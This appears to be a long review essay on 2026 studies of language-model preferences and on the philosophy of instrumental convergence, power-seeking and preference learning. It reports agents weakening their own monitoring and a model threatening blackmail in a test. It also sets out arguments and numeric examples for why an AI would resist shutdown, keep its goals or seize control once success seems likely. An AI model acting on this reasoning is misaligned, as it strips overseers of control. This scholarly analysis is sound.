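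The rankings may sometimes reflect competing sets of values. In the human data on whom to sacrifice, which came from many people, the largest ranking protected children and pregnant women, while a smaller one protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking was similar to the larger human one. But several models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, where values have no role. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. The model seems to have been confused about a fact. An unstable answer about whom to sacrifice could likewise reflect confusion about the question instead of a conflict of values.

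### Why two tests of transitivity disagree

Two other papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. A typical question offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers asked each question with the two options in both orders and combined the answers, so that any preference for one position cancelled out.

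They then looked at triples of portfolios where a model's first two choices implied what the third should be. The third choice matched in at least 95% of cases for eleven of the twelve models, and in 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. No model favoured a portfolio that was worse on both return and risk. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. For example, between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and an 8% return with a standard deviation of 20%, Qwen 3 8B's fitted preferences favour the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 8B's favour the safer one.

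The strength of these preferences was much less stable than their order. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others should not change the odds between those two, but it did for every model. Gemma 4 had the lowest average score on this test, 0.12 out of 1. In a single comparison, that score would mean the odds had shifted by a factor of about 15. Such a shift changes which portfolio a model favours only when the two are already close. When the two portfolios were identical, most models almost always chose by position.

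In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which described the worse moral violation. Each story showed the violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm. The tests used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, giving 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. In 36 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. That number fell to 8 when the researchers required a probability of at least 90% for every choice.

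Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or which choices were inconsistent, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least serious in Grok's ranking when only the order changed.

Subject matter explains part of the difference between the two papers. Each portfolio is described by two numbers, return and risk, and more return and less risk are both plainly good, whereas choosing between the moral stories means weighing one kind of wrong against another without a common scale. The treatment of order also matters, since Buchanan and Foster cancelled its effect while Wasson and colleagues analysed each order separately.

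The tests were also scored differently. Buchanan and Foster scored each triple of portfolios separately, but a set of moral choices failed if any of its 35 triples of principles formed a circle. If each triple independently had a one-in-seventy chance of forming a circle, about 40% of the sets would fail, which matches the result. The 60% pass rate could therefore be compatible with few circles overall, though there would be more if they were concentrated in a few sets.

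The effect of order is harder to dismiss. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models fitted a single ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as did most people in an earlier study. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. The fitted utilities of Mazeika and colleagues may have a similar problem, because they also averaged over order, although they did not pool different stories. An average may describe many answers well, but someone who asks a model for advice usually gets one answer, with the options in one order.

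Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the choices could have come from a mixture of rankings, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. This need not contradict Chawla and colleagues' results, since a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly. The two papers also used different models and questions. So far, the evidence suggests that language models choose fairly consistently when the options are easy to compare and much less consistently when they are not, and human choices show a similar contrast.

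### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

Asking a model to choose "A" or "B" mostly tests whether it has preferences, which is the first half of the definition of an agent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested the second half, whether models act on their preferences, by offering them the outcomes they preferred as a reward for good work.

The researchers first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, which varied by religion, nationality and animal species. By the standards of a choice test, the models had clear preferences. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. Within each group, the models almost always ranked saving more lives above saving fewer.

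The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Each task had two versions that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the prompts, and a majority vote determined whether one was better or they tied.

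Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 such comparisons, of which 3,865 were not ties. The pieces written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of those 3,865, which is indistinguishable from chance. They should have won clearly more than half if the preferences had worked as incentives. The table shows this result beside the other comparisons, leaving out ties.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Share won by the first (95% interval) |
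|---|---|---|
| Offers an outcome the model ranked high | Offers an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Offers an outcome the model ranked high | Offers funding for care at a children's hospital | 48.6% (45.7–51.4) |
| Asks for the model's best effort | Makes no such request | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

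A plain request for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the prospect of an outcome the model preferred did so in none. The models were therefore capable of better work, and the judges could recognize it. Harmful outcomes did have an effect, so the models' behavior depended at least partly on what the sponsor would fund.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations. Similarity in value between the two outcomes did not explain the result, because larger differences in utility did not lead to more wins. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either. Asking for effort made the texts longer and their vocabulary richer, but the preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on such measurable features.

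An offer and a request for effort are not fully comparable, because developers train models to follow instructions, whereas an offer works only if the model believes it. A model that cared about the outcome might still write no better if it thought the sponsor was fictional. The result for harmful outcomes is some evidence that models believed the sponsor was real, but it may instead reflect training to avoid helping with harm.

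Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who treats the fitted utilities as goals. A hungry rat presses a lever for food more than a full one does, but these models worked equally well for outcomes at the top and bottom of their rankings, so they do not seem to have been working for the sponsor's outcome. A direct request changed their work most, which fits Christiano's view that a prompt can determine what a model pursues.

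The preferences may still influence other decisions. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. The largest models in Mazeika's study also tended to name their preferred option when answering open questions. A model's ranking seems more useful for predicting what it will choose or recommend than how well it will perform a task.

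Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models because of the cost. Also, a model given an essay task can bring about an outcome only by writing a better essay. An agent carrying out a long task makes many choices, and its preferences might affect them.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Researchers can also look for unintended goals in a model's mistakes. If a machine consistently pursues the wrong goal, its failures should tend in the same direction. If they differ every time, no single goal is likely to explain them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to divide a model's error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one run to the next:

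error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. In ten runs, one model answers B every time. Another answers B four times, C three times and D three times. We can score each answer by writing 1 for the chosen option and 0 for each of the others, then adding up the squared differences from the correct answer written the same way. Every wrong answer has an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2, so both models have an average error of 2, even though the first always gives the same wrong answer and the second does not.

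The first model gives B every time, so its average answer is B and all of its error is bias. The second model's average is 0 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 each for C and D. Its squared bias is 1² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 1.34, and the remaining 0.66 of its error is variance. Variance makes up none of the first model's error and 33% of the second's. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence". Their main results use a related measure based on the logarithms of probabilities, but they found the same patterns with error-incoherence.

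The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and repairs to real software. The models did each task at least 30 times.

The share of error due to variance rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Difficulty could explain part of this, since models reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. On both the science questions and the software repairs, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally successful. But telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced the share for most of them, perhaps because they used the extra reasoning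 to correct mistakes.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell as the models got larger, but on the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, with a lot of noise. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

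The paper's title refers to the idea that more intelligent things behave less coherently, which one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposed in 2023. He supported it with a survey of 15 people. Four listed a total of 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six ranked them by how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The same was true within each group when living things, AI models and organisations were considered separately.

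The survey measured eleven people's opinions of these entities, not the entities' behaviour. It also used "coherence" in a different sense from the experiments. A government has more aims than a worm, so its behaviour is harder to explain by a single goal, but that does not mean its mistakes are more random.

Hägele and colleagues think their results suggest that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They acknowledge that their tasks had clear correct answers, and that they did not think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. When training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, because a better model will more reliably do what its training rewarded. The results therefore provide little evidence about the case that worries Soares, in which a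 machine learns a goal that its developers did not intend. They also did not investigate why longer reasoning leads to more varied errors.

Another weakness of the measure is that a model's failures may have a common cause even when variance makes up most of its error. A high share of variance shows only that the model does not fail in the same way every time. In the four-option example, suppose a model answers correctly nine times out of ten and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its error is 0.2, of which 0.02 is bias and 0.18, or 90%, is variance. A system that did the same harmful thing in one run out of ten would have the same score, although its failures would all be alike.

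Errors can also vary when an agent has a goal, since a poor chess player may lose in a different way each time while always trying to win. The figures come from 2025 models, so they may not apply to the agents of late 2026, which carry out much longer tasks.

Separating bias from variance requires many runs of the same task, which a single incident outside the laboratory does not provide. According to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026), OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour, but it could not determine why.

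## From having goals to seeking power over people

OpenAI's agents may have weakened their monitoring by mistake, or because it got in the way of something they were trying to do. Many people who worry about AI risk expect capable machines to resist interference and to try to gain control of money, computers and people, whatever goals they have. Their argument has four steps:

1. A capable machine has final goals, which it pursues for their own sake.
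2. Those goals differ from ours.
3. Power helps with almost any goal.
4. The machine therefore seeks power, at our expense if necessary.

People still disagree about whether capable machines will have lasting goals of their own, but suppose they do. Stuart Russell illustrates the danger with gorillas in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people want, because people are more intelligent. Hardly anyone wishes gorillas harm, but people destroy their habitat by clearing forests for farmland and timber. Russell thinks humans could end up in a similar position if they build machines more intelligent than themselves.

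### Why almost any goal would make power useful

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

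A machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi may not care about its own survival, but it can't calculate more digits once someone switches it off. More computers would let it calculate faster. People could interfere with its work, and they use land and energy that it could use for computers. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so he thinks even a very intelligent machine could have a goal this odd.

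An agent with a modest goal may still seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check makes it only slightly more certain, but it will keep checking if it gives up nothing to get the resources and has nothing better to do. Bostrom accepts that an agent may leave resources alone if they are hard to acquire or if equally powerful rivals already hold them.

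In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal. Putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. The argument works only if acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that neither of the two main philosophical accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports that claim.

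Joe Carlsmith turned the broader worry into an argument with six premises in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates them as predictions about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
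4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of six numbers. His estimates first came to about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. Someone can find every premise fairly likely and still think catastrophe unlikely, because if each had an 80% chance, the product would be about 26%.

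### Counting the goals that favour staying on

A small decision tree shows why a machine with unknown goals might resist shutdown. Suppose it can let someone switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or it can stay on and then choose between outcomes B, C and D. If we know nothing about what it wants, each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite. It should accept shutdown only if its favourite is A, so in three cases out of four it should stay on.

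*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) generalised this reasoning. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, discounted by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. One state offers at least as many options as another if every course of action open from the other has a counterpart open from it, perhaps after relabelling some states. A state in which the machine is off offers only one course of action, staying off.

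Turner and colleagues define the power that a state s gives the agent as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where V\*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can get by acting perfectly from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent gets whatever it does next. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

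Suppose that each outcome's reward in the small tree is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and that the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. The formula then gives the average reward of the best outcome within reach. Being off has a power of 0.5, because only one outcome is available. Being on has a power of 0.75, because that is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

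The theorems do not require rewards to be spread evenly like this. Suppose the machine values A at 3, B at 2, C at 1 and D at 0, so it prefers shutdown. If we reassign these four numbers in every possible way, the machine prefers shutdown in 6 of the 24 versions and staying on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer. This is what they mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

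The proof assumes that the agent acts perfectly and cares about a discounted sum of rewards for individual states. It does not show which rewards training would produce. The paper also conjectures that agents who care almost as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems do not establish this, and Thorstad complains that the paper gives little argument for it.

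One of Thorstad's objections replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three outcomes outside it, the machine's favourite will be in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most machines should choose to count sheep. Developers could then make machines safe just by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible machine would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then counting states is also a poor way to predict its choice in the original case.

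This objection shows that the three-in-four figure depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes, so it is not the probability that a real machine would resist shutdown. Similarly, which behaviour a utility function can fit depends on how much detail an observer uses to describe outcomes.

Thorstad also doubts that reshuffling goals helps much in predicting the goals a machine will have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of reshuffled versions of his values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Counting possible goals is therefore informative only if training might easily have produced any of them.

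### When options can be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim with fewer assumptions about the environment. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Suppose an agent can move to a situation where it could do everything it can do now and more. If it maximises expected utility, it cannot be worse off there and may be better off, so an agent with unknown goals is more likely to make the move than not. If the new range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to make the move.

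Survival is a simple example, because a machine that stays on could choose to do nothing. If doing nothing would have the same results as being off, then staying on gives the machine at least as much power as shutdown. Dreamland does not weaken this argument, which compares what the machine can bring about rather than counting outcomes. The argument does assume that the machine is indifferent to being on or off as such. Tarsney applies similar reasoning to free information, which an agent can always ignore, and more tentatively to money, energy and computing power.

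In most real choices, each option offers something the other lacks. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and makes the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gives each of the others 1/6. The table shows the expected utility of each option for two agents.

| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Making one outcome more likely |
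|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome is worth 0 and three are worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection against the single bad outcome, and the other agent wants a better chance of the single good one. Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we cannot say which option gives it more power in a sense that predicts its behaviour. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

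The prediction that agents will seek power is much stronger if an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would do nearly as well as possible by its own standards, whatever they are. Almost any expected-utility maximiser with that chance has strong reason to seek such power, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up a lot in the attempt. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have fairly little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for such control and seeking power is risky.

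One person can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but are so deferential that each would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them could bring about any order, so they all have absolute power. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would limit another's. The argument that machines will seek power by reducing ours therefore requires both that their goals conflict with ours and that they can win the conflict.

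Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, her desires are as likely to favour either one. With more acts or a series of choices, he finds only three biases:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results will usually have a middling expected utility, because good and bad results average out, whereas a predictable act is more likely to be the best option available, or the worst.
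- In many simple decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.
- She is more likely to choose acts that leave her more choices later.

The last of these is close to Turner's result. Suppose Sia can take a prize today or wait for a different one on each of the next four days. If each of the five prizes is equally likely to be her favourite, she should wait in four cases out of five.

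But a bias towards having more choices does not always favour survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably play. Killing off humanity could also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents tend to create situations that call for decisions.

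Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. His result for one-off choices has little bearing on power, because power is useful mainly for what it lets an agent do later. His examples of repeated choices are harder for Bostrom to answer, because they show that the same bias can favour survival in one environment and danger in another.

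### Whether an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom thinks agents generally have a reason to keep their current goals. A woman who wants a city flat now but expects to prefer a village house later may want to stop her preferences from changing, if she judges the future by what she wants today. Similarly, a machine with the goal of making paperclips will probably make more of them if it still has that goal tomorrow. For software that can copy itself or move to another computer, Bostrom thinks keeping its goals may matter more than preserving any particular computer it runs on.

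He allows for several exceptions. An agent might give itself the final goal of keeping its promises, so that others will trade with it. It might want to become compassionate, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much memory and will probably never matter. People also change their goals knowingly, as some do when they decide to have a child.

The bias towards keeping desires that Gallow describes has the same source as the machine's reason to stay on. If Sia keeps her desires, she can choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes them, she will certainly choose *a*. She may also care whether her desires change, so there are three possible outcomes: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she should keep her desires in two cases out of three.

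In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Their premise is that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. On the first day she has the goal and paints. On the second day she no longer has the goal and stops painting. On their view, she never fails to take a required means to the goal while she has it.

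The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue then and knows that it won't be unless she presses. Southan and his co-authors answer that the wall will remain unfinished only after she has stopped having that goal. The critic thinks this misses the point, because Marian is irrational to skip a necessary step while she still has the goal.

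Other critics traced the disagreement to how an agent evaluates the future. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips can either make ten a day for two days, or make ten on the first day, then switch to wanting cakes and make ten of those on the second. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10. If it judges each day by the goal it has that day, both options are worth 20, so it has no reason to protect its goals. One critic pointed out that such a machine might even want to give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

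In the same discussion, Southan accepted that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely, and said the paper does not predict what machines will do. He found it plausible that AI systems will judge the future by their present goals, but considered this an extra assumption about what they will be like. The critics seem right about Marian, but the paper still shows that the case for goal preservation needs a premise about how machines evaluate the future. That premise is reasonable for a machine built to carry out long plans, but does not hold for every conceivable intelligence.

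### Why people who could use money do not rob banks

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and would not sacrifice them for a large gain. Similarly, being a billionaire might help Gallow, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. If getting rich became quick and certain, only Gallow's reason would weaken.

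Thorstad uses the comparison to separate claims that Bostrom's statement does not distinguish. An agent may never pursue power that would be useful to it, because doing so would damage its other goals. An agent may also pursue some power, as people do when they work for a salary, without wanting to rule the world. Carlsmith's argument requires machines that would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad thinks most people would not want that much power even if they could get it.

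He also argues that ordinary misalignment is not enough to make a machine a threat. A machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A threatening machine would have to put far too little weight on not disempowering people, or so much weight on something else that it would disempower them anyway.

Suppose a machine values each unit of its work at 1 and human disempowerment at −1,000. It can complete 100 units under supervision, or 10,000 if it seizes control. Control is worth 9,000 to it and supervision is worth 100, so it will seize control if success is certain. It would not do so if it valued human disempowerment at −20,000. It also would not do so if it valued disempowerment at −1,000 but had no use for more than 500 units of work, because control would then be worth −500.

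Developers can give a machine the wrong goal by rewarding the wrong thing. Researchers tried to train one system to stack a red block on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The system learned to turn the red block over instead. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. A machine can also pursue the wrong goal when its surroundings change. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

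Thorstad thinks these examples depend on simple systems or on goals specified too crudely. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure sooner, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. He expects more capable systems with broader training to make fewer such mistakes.

GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it can tell right from wrong in this case, but weaker evidence of what a machine would do if it could carry out the plan. A model can describe blackmail as wrong and still threaten it, as Claude 4 did in a test. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says nobody has shown that ordinary training errors will grow into a willingness to disempower humanity.

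### Relying on machines to refuse power

Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank depends on his values, but the threat argument concerns machines whose values may differ. Carlsmith worries about relying on machines with alien motives to refuse power. If such machines become able to take control, human safety will depend on their choosing not to. A bank, by contrast, is protected by locks, cameras and the police as well as by its customers' consciences.

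Past restraint by the machine that values human disempowerment at −1,000 might not reassure us. Suppose it has a 1% chance of seizing control, and that if it fails it will lose the 100 units of work it could have done under supervision. An attempt is worth 0.01 × 9,000 = 90 to it, which is less than 100, so it will keep working for us. If its chance rises to 2%, an attempt is worth 180, and it will try. Its values have not changed, and someone who observed only its earlier good behaviour would have had no warning. Bostrom makes the same point about a machine that calculates digits of pi, which may cooperate with people as long as that leads to more digits and turn on them once it no longer does.

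A machine that put enough weight on people keeping control would refuse to seek power over them, however likely it was to succeed. Tarsney accepts that a machine might be averse to seeking power, but if we know nothing about its basic preferences, he sees no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. Thorstad would reply that we do know something, because developers train machines on human writing and try to make them behave well. The dispute then depends on how reliable training is, which theorems about random goals can't establish.

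Rory Svarc has pointed out that countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but do not inevitably destroy one another. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic, but answer that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which works only if each side can seriously harm the other. People may be unable to deter machines vastly more powerful than they are.

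Cappelen and colleagues also think the way people treat machines could increase the danger. If people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals, a desire for survival or power is more likely to lead to catastrophe. They need instrumental convergence only to lower the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points, and they do not claim that catastrophe is certain.

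This use of the argument is easier to defend than Bostrom's prediction about almost any intelligent agent, because deploying a machine that could take control of the world would be reckless even if there were only a small chance that it would want to. Thorstad's objections give reasons to think that chance is lower, but they don't show that it is negligible.

### Whether humans are a precedent

People serve as a precedent for dangerous machines in the gorilla comparison and as a counterexample in the bank comparison. Both comparisons are sound, but they concern different claims. People have near-absolute power over gorillas, and what happens to gorillas has depended on what people want. Demand for land and timber has destroyed much of their habitat, while concern for gorillas has led people to create reserves. This supports the claim that weaker creatures can suffer when stronger ones pursue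 unrelated goals.

People are good evidence against the claim that any agent with goals will take whatever power would help it. Many people gather far more wealth than they need, often for status, as Bostrom notes, but most would not seriously harm others to get it. They have many goals, usually including respect for other people.

People also rarely have the chance to take control of everything, so their ordinary restraint is limited evidence of what they would do if they could. Some rulers have done terrible harm to others in pursuit of power, so human values do not always prevent it. The bank comparison is a reason to expect restraint from a machine that shares most people's concern for others, but a machine as indifferent to people as a logging company is to gorillas could harm them without malice.

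## Aligning machines with human preferences

A machine whose goals matched what people want would have no reason to harm them in pursuit of something else, as a logging company harms gorillas. The preference-based account therefore suggests making machines safe by treating a person as an agent, working out what she prefers, and building a machine that brings it about.

Developers who write down a goal themselves may reward the wrong thing, as researchers did with the system that turned over a red block instead of stacking it. One remedy is to have the machine infer the goal from people's behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

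### Learning what people want

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Suppose a driver avoids motorways and slows down near schools. A machine that copied her turns could not find its way in another city, but one that inferred how she weighs time against safety could plan a route there, perhaps a better one than she would find herself.

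In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them. Suppose an assistant is about to book a holiday. It assigns a 60% chance to its user valuing the booking at 10 and a 40% chance to her valuing it at −10. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the assistant shows her the plan first, and she cancels if she does not want the holiday, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The assistant therefore has a reason to let her stop it, which a machine certain of its goal would lack.

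This reason depends on her judging well. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, asking her is worth 6 − 10*e*, so if she errs more than 40% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences should not always obey her. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conclude that such a robot would take control away from her.

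Language model developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and say which is better. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

### The noisy-choice formula

Each of these methods needs a rule that connects preferences with choices. People do not always choose what they like best, so the usual rule allows for mistakes. It makes the probability of choosing an option *c* proportional to exp(β × U(*c*)), where U(*c*) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. With two options,

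P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B)))).

When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better option. With β at 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time if the utility gap is 1, and 95% of the time if the gap is 3. The formula can also be used to infer utilities from choices. If people prefer one answer to another in 73% of comparisons, a reward model with β at 1 should score the preferred answer one unit higher.

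The formula treats mistakes as random noise, but people repeat some mistakes consistently. Suppose a man who is trying to lose weight buys a doughnut on nine mornings out of ten because he walks past a bakery when he is hungry. With β at 1, the formula values the doughnut about 2.2 units above going without, so a machine that used this estimate to help him would have doughnuts delivered. Owain Evans and colleagues tried to fix this by adding particular biases to the model, such as hyperbolic discounting, and inferring them together with the preferences, but this works only for biases someone has thought to include.

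### Why behaviour does not settle what a person wants

The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utility gap. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore look just like a careless person with strong ones, which does little harm because both rank the options the same way. Reversing the signs of both β and the utility gap is more serious because it reverses the ranking. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. The formula gives this figure if β is 1 and she values tea one unit more than coffee, but also if β is −1 and she values tea one unit less, which would mean she always aims at what she least wants. Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every choice, so watching her for longer will not show which is correct.

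Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this result. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour a "planner". Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

Scientists with too many explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description, and find that it does not help here. Turning a sensible description of someone into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. Some absurd descriptions are probably shorter than the sensible one:

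- she wants nothing, and would behave as she does whatever she wanted;
- at every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing;
- at every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she is doing, and always fails.

Each of these absurd descriptions needs only a record of her behaviour and a few lines of code. A sensible description also has to say which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were, such as how much of a student's offer for a keyboard came from the social security number she had just written down. Her behaviour alone does not contain that information, so the sensible description is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it, and the lengths depend on the programming language. But the reversed person is a problem in any ordinary programming language, and favouring programs that run quickly does not get rid of the absurd descriptions.

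People nevertheless infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. The most basic is that β is positive, so that people tend to get what they want. Practical systems include this assumption, which rules out the reversed person but does not settle whether the man eats doughnuts because he wants them or from weakness of will.

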